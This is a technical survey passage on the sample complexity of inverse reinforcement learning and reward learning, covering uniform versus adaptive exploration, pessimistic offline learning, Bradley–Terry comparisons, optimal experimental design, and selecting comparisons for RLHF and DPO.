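In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step.

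Every reward in the set has the form

R(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − (a penalty of zero or more if the expert never takes a in s),

where V may differ from step to step. The first two terms are potential shaping without a discount, with the sign of the potential reversed. The learner can choose V freely, so it has to estimate only two things from data: the transition probabilities, which determine E[V(s′)], and the actions that the expert takes.

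With a simulator, uniform sampling is a simple method. The learner queries every combination of state, action and step once per round, updates its estimate of the transitions, and stops when the uncertainty is at most ε everywhere. If the expert's policy is known, the number of queries is of order

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for every method, including adaptive ones. In the worst case, therefore, no clever choice of queries improves on uniform sampling by more than constants and logarithms.

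The lower bound comes from processes in which the learner must detect small differences in transition probabilities. In one construction, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one hidden action that reaches the good state slightly more often. The process stays in whichever state it reaches for the rest of the episode, so a difference of ε/H in probability can change the return by about ε. The learner must find the hidden action to know how large a penalty keeps the expert's choice optimal. Detecting a difference of ε/H takes about H²/ε² samples, and higher confidence adds a factor of log(1/δ). The learner must repeat the test for every state, action and step, which multiplies the number of samples by SAH. If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool samples across steps, and the bound has H² instead of H³.

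The additional factor of S comes from a second construction, in which an action can lead to many next states and slightly raises or lowers the probability of each. A reward in the set may assign any values to these states, including values that are high where the probability rises and low where it falls, so that the small changes add up. The number of patterns the learner must tell apart grows exponentially with S, so the number of samples it needs is proportional to S. For one fixed assignment of values, Hoeffding's inequality would suffice and this factor would disappear.

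The two bounds grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. With 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 25,000 queries and the upper bound about 7 billion. By Hoeffding's inequality, about a million direct reward labels between −1 and 1 would be enough to cover all 480 combinations of state, action and step. Those labels would also identify the reward, rather than only a set that contains it.

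Some common restrictions on the reward remove the guarantee. Suppose that rewards may depend only on the state, and that the expert's action is slightly more likely than the alternative to reach state X rather than state Y. The reward must then be at least as high in X as in Y. If a small estimation error reverses which action appears more likely to reach X, the estimated reward set requires the opposite order. The true and estimated reward sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the transition probabilities.

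When the expert's policy is unknown, the learner also has to find out which actions the expert takes. One observation per state and step is enough for a deterministic expert. If the expert randomises and takes each of its actions with probability at least πₘᵢₙ, the chance of missing a given action in n observations is at most (1−πₘᵢₙ)ⁿ. When πₘᵢₙ is small, this adds on the order of SH log(1/δ)/πₘᵢₙ queries. This number does not depend on ε, because the set of rewards depends on which actions the expert takes, not on how often it takes them.

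*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar lower bound for discounted processes, with 1/(1−γ)² in place of H². It also considers additional experts known to fall short of the optimum by at most ξ. These experts can narrow the set of rewards, but how often they take each action now matters. A bad action could be much worse if an imperfect expert takes it once in a hundred attempts than if the expert takes it half the time. In some problems the learner therefore needs at least on the order of q²S log(1/δ)/(ε²πₘᵢₙ) samples, where q < 1 is the largest shortfall divided by πₘᵢₙ. When the shortfalls are this small, uniform sampling is again optimal up to logarithmic factors.

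### Exploring without a simulator

Learning a good policy may not require every reward to be accurate. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead requires that the policy trained on the recovered reward lose at most ε of return. For rewards between 0 and 1, uniform sampling with a simulator achieves this with a number of queries of order H⁵SA/ε², up to logarithms. Up to H reward errors can accumulate in an episode, so each must be at most ε/H. After n queries of one combination of step, state and action, the uncertainty about its reward is of order H/√n, because any error in the transitions is multiplied by the value of the next state, which can be as large as H. Each combination therefore needs about H⁴/ε² queries, and there are HSA combinations.

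This agrees with the H³ in the previous bound, since requiring a reward error of ε/H instead of ε multiplies that bound by H². The factor S is missing because the target is easier. According to *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier analyses compare the sets through reference rewards fixed in advance, so they do not need estimates that hold for the worst reward in the set.

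The main contribution of *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is AceIRL, an algorithm for a learner that can only run policies from the initial state. AceIRL gives each state-action pair an uncertainty that shrinks with more visits, and bounds the error in return by summing these uncertainties along possible paths. A greedy version follows the path with the largest total. The full version solves a convex optimisation problem to find the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty after the next batch of episodes, counting only uncertainty that affects policies that might still be optimal.

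Both versions have the same worst-case bound, H⁵SA/ε², as uniform sampling with a simulator. Adaptive sampling can therefore make up for the lack of a simulator in the worst case, but it does not improve the rate. The full version also has a second bound, which can be smaller when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

In the experiments, the simulator still made a large difference where some states were hard to reach. The table gives the number of samples needed, averaged over 50 runs, for the regret to fall below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

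| Process | Uniform, with simulator | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random processes | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

Four Paths has four corridors of ten states each, with a reward at the end of one corridor, and moves sometimes go the wrong way. Double Chain is a row of 31 states with a start in the middle and a reward at one end. In both, full AceIRL needed about six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator, but roughly half as many as random exploration. In the small gridworld and the randomly generated processes, every method needed few samples, and the choice of method made little difference.

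AceIRL updated its exploration policy after every 50 episodes in the first two processes. With updates every 200 episodes, the full version needed 16,160 samples in Four Paths, about as many as random exploration, and the greedy version needed 52,000. The greedy version keeps returning to the path that was most uncertain at the start of a batch, long after it has learned enough about that path.

The worst-case formula gives little information about these numbers. For Four Paths, H⁵SA is about 525 million. Even if the allowed loss ε is 4 units of return, out of a possible 10 or so, dividing by ε² leaves more than 30 million. The 40% target is lenient, so the experiments do not show how the methods compare when the engineer wants a nearly optimal policy.

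With a fixed log, the learner cannot explore at all. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, ask how compatible a given reward is with the demonstrations, measured by how far the expert falls short of the best return under that reward. With exploration, estimating the transitions for this purpose takes a number of samples of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε². With a log, the bound is of order

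H⁴ log(1/δ) (S + log(1/δ))/(ε² dₘᵢₙ),

where dₘᵢₙ is the smallest probability in the log's distribution, leaving out pairs with probability zero. Apart from the extra H and logarithm, 1/dₘᵢₙ has replaced the number of pairs SA, as 1/Dₘᵢₙ replaced N for reward labels. No amount of logged data reveals what happens at the pairs left out, so Lazzati and colleagues use modified measures of compatibility that allow for the log's partial coverage.

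### Cautious learning from fixed data

A log of competent behaviour often covers the best policy well and many bad actions poorly. Whether this coverage is enough depends on how the agent treats the poorly covered actions.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 labels for an action worth 0.9 and a single yes-or-no label for each of nine actions worth 0.5. With probability 99.8%, at least one of the nine has received a yes and so has an estimated reward of 1. An agent that maximises R̂ then picks such an action and loses 0.4. Although the labels cover the best action almost perfectly, choosing the highest estimate favours actions with few labels, because their estimates depend most on chance.

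A cautious learner subtracts a margin b(s,a) from each estimate before optimising. From the union bound above, a suitable margin is

b(s,a) = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n(s,a))),

or 1 if the pair has no labels. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055 for the action with 1,000 labels and 1.73 for the others. The first now scores about 0.845 and every other action scores below zero, so the agent chooses correctly.

To see why covering only the optimal policy suffices, let π̂ be optimal for the marked-down reward R̂ − b, and let Ĵ be the return under that reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, R̂ differs from R by at most b at every pair. The marked-down reward is then never too high, so J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂), and Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π\*) because π̂ is optimal for it. Therefore

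regret ≤ J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ d\*(R − R̂ + b) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) Σ d\* b.

Only pairs that the optimal policy visits contribute to the last sum. The χ² penalty discussed earlier also removes the dependence on the coverage of π̂, but it subtracts one penalty for the whole policy instead of a margin at each pair.

The number of labels follows by setting n = M × D. If the optimal policy visits m pairs and has coverage constant K\*, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Σ d\*/√D ≤ √(mK\*), so a regret of at most ρ takes about

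M = 2mK\* ln(2N/δ)/((1−γ)²ρ²)

labels. The total number of pairs appears only in the logarithm, and the smallest probability does not appear at all. Some optimal policy is deterministic, so m need not exceed the number of states.

Caution does not help when the log has few labels for the best policy's actions. If the action worth 0.9 has one label and an action worth 0.5 has 1,000, the cautious agent chooses the second and loses 0.4. More labels for that action cannot change this. An engineer who can still collect data should therefore collect it where the uncertainty is large, as AceIRL does.

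Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a bound of this type for a log of K episodes when the transitions are unknown as well. Their learner reduces the estimated value of each pair by an amount that shrinks with the number of times the log contains it. The regret is at most

2H √(S ln(SAHK/δ)) × E[Σ 1/√(visits + 1)],

where the expectation follows the optimal policy through an episode and "visits" counts how often the log contains each pair on the way. Here the reduction covers uncertainty about the transitions. The rewards come from separate questions to a human teacher.

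### Asking fewer questions

Kong and Yang choose the questions they ask the teacher so that the number of questions does not grow as the allowed regret shrinks. Each true reward is either 0 or 1, and the teacher answers "good" or "bad" with some noise, but is correct with probability more than 1/2 + Δ at every state-action pair. The learner therefore only needs to find out which answer is more likely to get the reward exactly right.

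For a single pair, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a majority of n answers is wrong by exp(−2nΔ²). Getting all N rewards right with probability 1 − δ therefore takes at most ln(N/δ)/(2Δ²) answers per pair. If the teacher is right 80% of the time (Δ = 0.3), ten pairs need about 30 answers each for 95% confidence, compared with 300 each to estimate arbitrary rewards to within 0.1. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time (Δ = 0.05), the number rises to about 1,060, so the reduction depends on asking questions that the teacher can answer reliably.

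The method first explores without rewards to collect a pool of pairs. It then repeatedly selects the pair on which two models of the teacher can disagree most while still nearly agreeing on the pairs already selected. The selection does not depend on the teacher's answers, so the learner can ask all its questions in one batch. Once the possible disagreement is below Δ for every pair in the pool, the learner can recover all of their rewards.

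The number of questions is of order H × dim²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, where dim measures how flexible the set of models is. If every pair has its own unrelated reward, dim is N, and the bound is worse than the one for taking a majority vote at each pair. The method has an advantage when answers about some pairs give information about others.

In a small simulation with this structure, the active method needed about 70 questions to find a policy within 0.02 of the optimum, while passive learning needed about 200. With Δ = 0.05, getting within 0.01 took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment. For a fixed number of questions, the learned policy's average error fell from 0.05 at Δ = 0.02 to 0.005 at Δ = 0.1.

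Exploration still needs more episodes as ε shrinks, on the order of H⁴SA/ε² for small ε in a finite process without further structure. This is a good trade when simulated steps are easy to generate and human judgements are hard to obtain. Keeping the number of questions small depends on rewards being clearly good or bad, since Δ is small and more questions are needed when the teacher is close to guessing at some pairs.

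## Choosing data when rewards share features or labels are comparisons

When every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, a label at one pair carries no information about any other, and the number of labels grows with the number of pairs N. Learned rewards usually have more structure. The standard assumption is that the reward is linear in d known features,

R(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a),

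or θ·φ(s,a) for short. The engineer knows the feature vector φ(s,a) of every pair and learns only the d weights in θ. For a language model, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note, the features usually come from removing the last layer of a pretrained network.

The earlier process with 20 yes-or-no features and four actions has 4,194,304 state-action pairs. Suppose each action's reward is a constant plus one weight for each feature that holds. Then the reward function has only d = 4 × 21 = 84 parameters, and a label for an action in one state gives information about that action's reward in all 1,048,576 states.

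### How labels combine

Suppose the engineer draws n labels from D, each with noise of variance σ², and fits θ by least squares. Let V = Σ D φφᵀ, a d × d matrix that records how strongly D samples each direction in feature space. For large n, the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately σ²V⁻¹/n, so the variance of the estimated reward at a pair is

σ² ℓ(s,a)/n, where ℓ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(s,a).

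Statisticians call ℓ the leverage of the pair. If each pair has its own feature, V is a diagonal matrix with entries D(s,a), and the leverage is 1/D(s,a). The variance is then σ²/(nD(s,a)), which is the noise variance divided by the number of labels at that pair. If pairs share features, the leverage can be far below 1/D(s,a), and it can be finite even where D is zero.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

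An engineer who wants every reward to be accurate should choose the D with the smallest maximum leverage. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, apply to reward learning, identifies it. If the feature vectors span all d dimensions, three properties of D are equivalent:

- D minimises the largest leverage;
- D maximises the determinant of V;
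- the largest leverage under D is exactly d.

At least one such D uses no more than d(d+1)/2 pairs, which is 3,570 for 84 features.

The average leverage under any D is Σ D φᵀV⁻¹φ, which equals the trace of V⁻¹V and is therefore d. The largest leverage is at least the average, so it is at least d under every distribution. The distribution that maximises det V attains this bound. Moving a small fraction t of its probability to a single pair (s,a) changes V to (1−t)V + tφφᵀ, and log det V initially changes at the rate ℓ(s,a) − d. At a maximum this rate cannot be positive for any pair, so no leverage exceeds d.

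With one feature per pair, d equals N and the largest leverage is 1/Dₘᵢₙ. The determinant is the product of all the probabilities, which is largest when they are equal. The theorem then gives the uniform distribution and the factor N, as in the bound for unrelated rewards.

The replacement of N by d also applies to the conversion from average error to largest error. Suppose R and R̂ are both linear in the features, so that the error at each pair is w·φ for some vector w. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

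e(s,a)² ≤ ℓ(s,a) × wᵀVw,

and wᵀVw is the average squared error. If E is the largest error and ε the average error, the average squared error is at most Eε. Under the optimal D this gives E² ≤ dEε, and hence E ≤ dε. For squared errors, the factor √N similarly becomes √d.

In the example with 84 features, uniform sampling is optimal because it gives every pair a leverage of exactly 84. When rewards at different pairs were unrelated, an average error of 0.000024 still allowed errors of 1 at 100 pairs. If the true and learned rewards are both linear in the features, the same average guarantees an error of at most 0.002 at every pair. With σ = 0.5, about 8,400 labels reduce the standard error at every pair to 0.05, whereas unrelated rewards would require 419 million.

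Uniform sampling can be suboptimal. For example, 1,001 pairs might differ only in a number x, evenly spaced from −1 to 1, with reward a + bx, so that d = 2. Under uniform sampling, the leverage is about 1 + 3x², which reaches 4 at the ends. With half of the labels at each end, the leverage is 1 + x², which never exceeds 2. Labels at the ends determine a straight line most precisely, so the optimal distribution gives no weight to the other 999 pairs.

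For larger problems, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds a nearly optimal D. It starts from any distribution with an invertible V, finds the pair with the highest leverage, moves some probability to it, and repeats until the highest leverage is close to d.

### What fails when the reward is not linear

Suppose the true reward in the last example is 1 − x², which peaks in the middle and is zero at both ends. An engineer who samples only the ends fits R̂ = 0 everywhere. The average error under D is then zero, but the error at the best pair is 1. Under uniform sampling, the best straight line is the constant 2/3. It is just as useless for choosing a pair, but the engineer can tell from its average error of 0.26 that the model is wrong.

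The damage is limited if the linear model is nearly right. Let R = θ·φ + b, where the misfit b is at most ζ in size at every pair. With unlimited labels, least squares shifts the estimated reward at a pair with features φ by

φᵀV⁻¹ Σ D(s′,a′) φ(s′,a′) b(s′,a′).

By Cauchy–Schwarz, this shift is at most ζ√ℓ(s,a), so under the optimal D the total error is at most ζ(1 + √d). For 84 features and a misfit of 0.01, the bound is 0.10, and more labels do not reduce it.

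As a precaution, the engineer can draw half of the labels from the optimal distribution and half uniformly. The matrix V is then at least half as large in every direction as under the optimal distribution alone, so no leverage exceeds 2d. In the straight-line example, the largest leverage rises only from 2 to 2.5, and some labels now come from the middle of the line. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) similarly warn in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that features which cannot express people's preferences may bias the estimated reward and lead to worse policies.

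### The Bradley–Terry model

People often find it easier to say which of two items is better than to score each one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the first item with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the first item's reward minus the second's. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when Δ is 1, 88% when Δ is 2 and 95% when Δ is 3.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every Δ unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant. Comparisons do determine the scale of the rewards if the model of how people err is correct, because doubling the rewards would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one.

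The missing constant doesn't matter when choosing among answers to one question, but it can matter in a process with several states. If people compare only actions available in the same state, each state has its own unknown constant. For the fruit-picking robot, subtracting 1 from both rewards in the far field leaves every such comparison unchanged. Work in the far field is then worth 0, so the robot stays in the near field and has a regret of 4. Comparisons of whole trajectories can reveal the difference between the fields. Zhu and colleagues cover this case by replacing the features of a single action with their sum along the trajectory.

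A comparison is less informative when its outcome is predictable. For large samples, each comparison is about as informative as a direct measurement of the reward difference Δ with noise variance 1/(p(1−p)), where p is the probability of one of the two outcomes. This variance is 4 when the rewards are equal and about 22 when they differ by 3.

### Comparisons as a graph

If every item has its own reward, the comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone compares. The shape of this graph determines how precisely the engineer can estimate the difference in reward between two items. For ten items and n comparisons, suppose first that each comparison measures a difference with noise of variance 1.

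In a chain, each item is compared only with its neighbours. Each of the nine links receives n/9 comparisons, so the estimated difference between its two items has variance 9/n. The estimated difference between the two end items is the sum of these nine independent estimates, so its variance is 9 × 9/n = 81/n, the largest for any pair.

A star compares one central item with each of the other nine. Each of the nine links again has variance 9/n, but any two outer items are only two links apart, so the worst variance is 18/n.

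With all 45 pairs compared equally often, each pair receives n/45 comparisons. The direct comparison of two items has variance 45/n, and each of the eight other items provides an indirect route with variance 90/n. Least squares weights these nine independent estimates by the reciprocals of their variances, and the reciprocals add:

n/45 + 8 × n/90 = n/9.

By symmetry, comparisons among the other eight items do not affect the estimate. The variance is therefore 9/n for every pair of items.

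For ten items, comparing all pairs equally often gives the smallest worst variance any design can achieve. Ten rewards with an unknown common constant have nine free parameters, so the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem applies with d = 9. For N items, the worst variances are (N−1)²/n for the chain, 2(N−1)/n for the star and (N−1)/n for all pairs. A star of 1,000 items needs only 999 different pairs instead of 499,500, and its worst variance is twice the optimum. If the comparison graph is disconnected, no number of comparisons within its pieces determines the difference between items in different pieces.

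The designs rank differently when the rewards differ. In the last column of the table, the rewards are the integers from 0 to 9. The chain follows this order, and the centre of the star is one of the two middle items.

| Design | Worst variance, equal noise of 1 | Bradley–Terry, equal rewards | Bradley–Terry, rewards 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 81/n | 324/n | about 412/n |
| Star | 18/n | 72/n | about 1,863/n |
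| All pairs | 9/n | 36/n | about 393/n |

The star becomes the worst design because it compares a middling item with the best and the worst, and people almost always agree on the answer to each of those comparisons. The chain compares only items of similar rank, which makes up for the long paths between its items. An engineer with a rough ranking should therefore compare items that are close in it, while one without a ranking should spread the comparisons evenly.

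### Error in the directions the data cover

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that covers both graphs and shared features. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two compared items, and let Σ_D be the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons. If the comparisons cover every direction that matters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

√((θ̂−θ)ᵀ Σ_D (θ̂−θ)) ≤ (C/h) √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

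Here C is a universal constant, and h is the value of p(1−p) at a reward difference of LB, where L bounds the length of the feature vectors and B bounds the length of θ. Increasing LB from 1 to 5 reduces h from 0.197 to 0.0066 and makes the bound 30 times as large.

The left side weights errors by how well the data cover each direction. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error in any reward difference z·θ is at most √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z) times the right side. This factor is 9 for the two ends of the ten-item chain and 3 for any two items when all pairs are compared equally often. It serves the same purpose as the coverage constant for unrelated rewards. If z lies outside the span of the data, the error in z·θ has no bound.

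An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward may choose one whose features lie in a direction the data covers poorly. The paper gives an example with four actions in which this agent's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In the same example, the regret of a pessimistic agent, which marks down uncertain estimates, shrinks as 1/√n.

In general, the pessimistic agent's regret is at most the right side of the bound times √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u), up to a constant, where u is the best policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector. The data therefore need to cover only the direction of u well. The engineer can choose any reference vector, because subtracting it from all features changes no comparison. Suppose two actions have features (1,1) and (1,0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so with a reference of zero the bound is infinite.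 Using (1,0) as the reference removes the shared first feature, and the factor is 1. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method has regret at least proportional to this kind of coverage factor times √(d/n).

Labellers sometimes rank K answers at once, which yields K(K−1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, so the comparison graph for the group is complete. The reward model for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, was fitted to these comparisons as if they were separate. According to the same paper, this method and fitting the whole ranking both give good policies, but fitting the whole ranking has smaller variance when there are many labels.

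### Selecting comparisons in a single batch

Zhu and colleagues assume that the comparisons are already there. Scheid and colleagues choose them, for a developer who has many prompts with several answers each and can afford to label only T comparisons. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the feature difference for every pair of answers to the same prompt.
2. Run the Frank–Wolfe algorithm on these differences to find a nearly optimal distribution.
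3. Label each comparison in proportion to its probability, rounding up.
4. Estimate θ once from all the answers, and pick the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

The developer chooses all the comparisons before seeing any label, which suits the usual practice of sending labellers large batches. Comparing two answers with nearly the same features gives almost no information, even if both are excellent, because the difference in their features, z, is almost zero.

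Under the optimal distribution, zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z is at most d for every candidate comparison. Multiplying √d by the estimation error, which is of order √(d/T), gives a regret of order d/√T up to logarithmic factors, even for the prompt with the largest loss. Scheid and colleagues also prove that when d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d², every method has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times d/√T.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds on expected regret are far apart. The feature vectors and θ have length at most 1, so regret is at most 2. With 16 features and a million comparisons, the upper bound is about 1.95 and the lower bound is 0.000027. The theorem supports the choice of design, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

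Seeing all the prompts first also matters. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time, and the answers to every prompt but the last differ only in one feature, while the answers to the last differ only in another. When the last prompt arrives, the developer has learned nothing about the second feature and has one comparison left. Scheid and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can guarantee vanishing regret when arbitrary prompts arrive one at a time.

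### Selecting comparisons and teachers together

Scheid and colleagues choose comparisons as if all were equally noisy. Liu and colleagues object that this design omits the factor p(1−p), so it may not be optimal under the Bradley–Terry model. The last column of the table above shows how much this factor can matter. Because the factor depends on the unknown rewards, Liu and colleagues choose comparisons one at a time and update θ̂ after each answer.

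The algorithm also chooses which teacher to ask. A teacher with rationality c prefers the first item with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−cΔ)), and c may differ between subjects such as law and music. One answer adds c²p(1−p)zzᵀ to the information matrix. At each step the algorithm picks the conversation and teacher that most increase the determinant of this matrix, as the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem suggests. An answer multiplies the determinant by 1 + c²p(1−p)zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is the current matrix, so the algorithm only has to compute this factor for each candidate.

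A more rational teacher can be less informative. For Δ = 2, the factor c²p(1−p) falls from 0.105 when c = 1 to 0.071 when c = 2. The more rational teacher almost always prefers the better item, so the choices show which item is better but little about the size of the difference. For a given Δ, a teacher is most informative when c is about 2.4/Δ.

The researchers first selected 1,000 labels in a simulation with five features, 20 teachers and 10,000 candidate conversations. They then used PRISM, a dataset of 42,306 comparisons with information about the annotators, and features from the language model Gemma-7b-it. After 5,000 labels, they used each learned reward to choose among two to four responses per question and averaged the human scores of the chosen responses.

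| Selection method | Average distance of θ̂ from θ, simulation | Score of chosen responses, batches of 50 | Score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and teachers | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Conversations only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Teachers only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Conversations only, ignoring p(1−p) | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Random | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection ranked first in both settings. In the simulation, most of the improvement came from selecting conversations. On PRISM, selecting conversations alone did worse than random choice, and joint selection beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. The simulation result is also less impressive than the ranking suggests. The true θ has length 1.12, so an estimate of zero would have an error of 1.12, slightly less than joint selection's average error.

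PRISM is a hard test for these methods because d is 3,072. Even a perfect design with 5,000 Bradley–Terry comparisons would leave a standard error of about 1.6 in the worst reward difference, if the data were the only constraint on θ. The condition T ≥ d² in the theorems of Scheid and colleagues would require 9.4 million comparisons. With batches of 50, the joint method ranked 91% of pairs correctly on an easy benchmark of general instructions, compared with 79% for random selection. On a benchmark of code comparisons, no method exceeded 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

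The joint method takes a measure of each teacher's rationality as an input. Liu and colleagues estimated this from existing preference data before selecting conversations. A developer without such data would first have to collect some.

### Selecting comparisons for the final policy

Maximising the determinant spreads information over all the directions of θ, including those that hardly affect the trained model's behaviour. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead choose comparisons for their effect on the final policy. The developer generates many answers from a reference model at little expense, then chooses which pairs to send to labellers.

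They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference π₀ satisfies

R(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x.

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can put the policy's log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry model and fit them directly to the labels.

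The criterion follows from two approximations. Close to the optimal parameters θ\*, the penalised objective is flat to first order, so the regret is proportional to (θ̂−θ\*)ᵀ I (θ̂−θ\*). Here I is the Fisher information matrix of the policy, which measures how much each change in θ changes the answers. With n comparisons drawn from D, the covariance of θ̂ is of order Σ_D⁻¹/n, where z is now the gradient of the difference in log-ratios, multiplied by β. Averaging the quadratic expression then gives a penalised regret of order

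trace(I Σ_D⁻¹)/n.

Han and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for DPO when n is large enough, and a lower bound for any estimator of the policy's parameters, averaged over a prior on θ\*. The two bounds contain the same trace but different constants. The trace leaves out p(1−p), as does the design of Scheid and colleagues, so the constants must account for any variation in how predictable the answers are.

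For one prompt with a separate parameter for each answer, the trace has a simple meaning. Apart from a factor that depends on β, it equals

Σ πᵢπⱼ × (variance factor of the estimated difference between i and j),

with the sum running over pairs of answers. The variance factor is the 81, 18 or 9 of the ten-item example. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz design minimises the largest of these factors, whereas this criterion minimises an average weighted by how often the trained policy gives both answers.

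Suppose the policy gives one answer with probability 0.91 and nine others with probability 0.01 each. Comparing all pairs equally often gives a criterion of 0.77. Drawing both answers from the policy gives 0.80, because nearly every comparison then involves the common answer. The best design gives 0.61 by comparing the common answer with a rare one about half the time and two rare answers the other half. Either of the first two methods therefore needs roughly 30% more labels than the best design to reach the same bound.

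The true criterion depends on θ\*, which nobody knows before collecting labels, so the practical version uses the reference model's parameters instead. The resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one, and the constant depends on how far θ\* is from those parameters. The candidate answers also come from the reference model, so they are unlikely to include a bad answer that only the trained model would give often. Envelope sampling addresses this by drawing outputs that optimisation could make common.

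In two simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the practical design did almost as well as the design using the true θ\*. Uniform sampling needed more labels to reach the same regret. Drawing answers in proportion to their reference probabilities did poorly, and in the simulation with unrelated items it improved little with more labels. Both simulations used a very uneven reference policy, so these draws rarely include the least probable answers.

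Two experiments with language models followed. In the first, GPT-2-large continued film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The researchers tested two choices separately:

- which 175 of 1,000 prompts to label, with two responses for each prompt;
- which two of eight responses to compare for each of 175 prompts.

In both cases, the selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than an arbitrary selection of the same size.

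The second experiment used Pythia-2.8B and a pool of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers. The researchers trained it on 50% or 60% of the pool (80,400 or 96,480 comparisons). GPT-4.1 then compared each model's answers with the answers that people had preferred in the dataset. The model trained on the selected comparisons won more often than the one trained on an arbitrary subset, at both training-set sizes and all three sampling temperatures. The language-model experiments compared the method only with arbitrary selection, so they support choosing comparisons carefully but do not show that the trace criterion is better than maximising the determinant.
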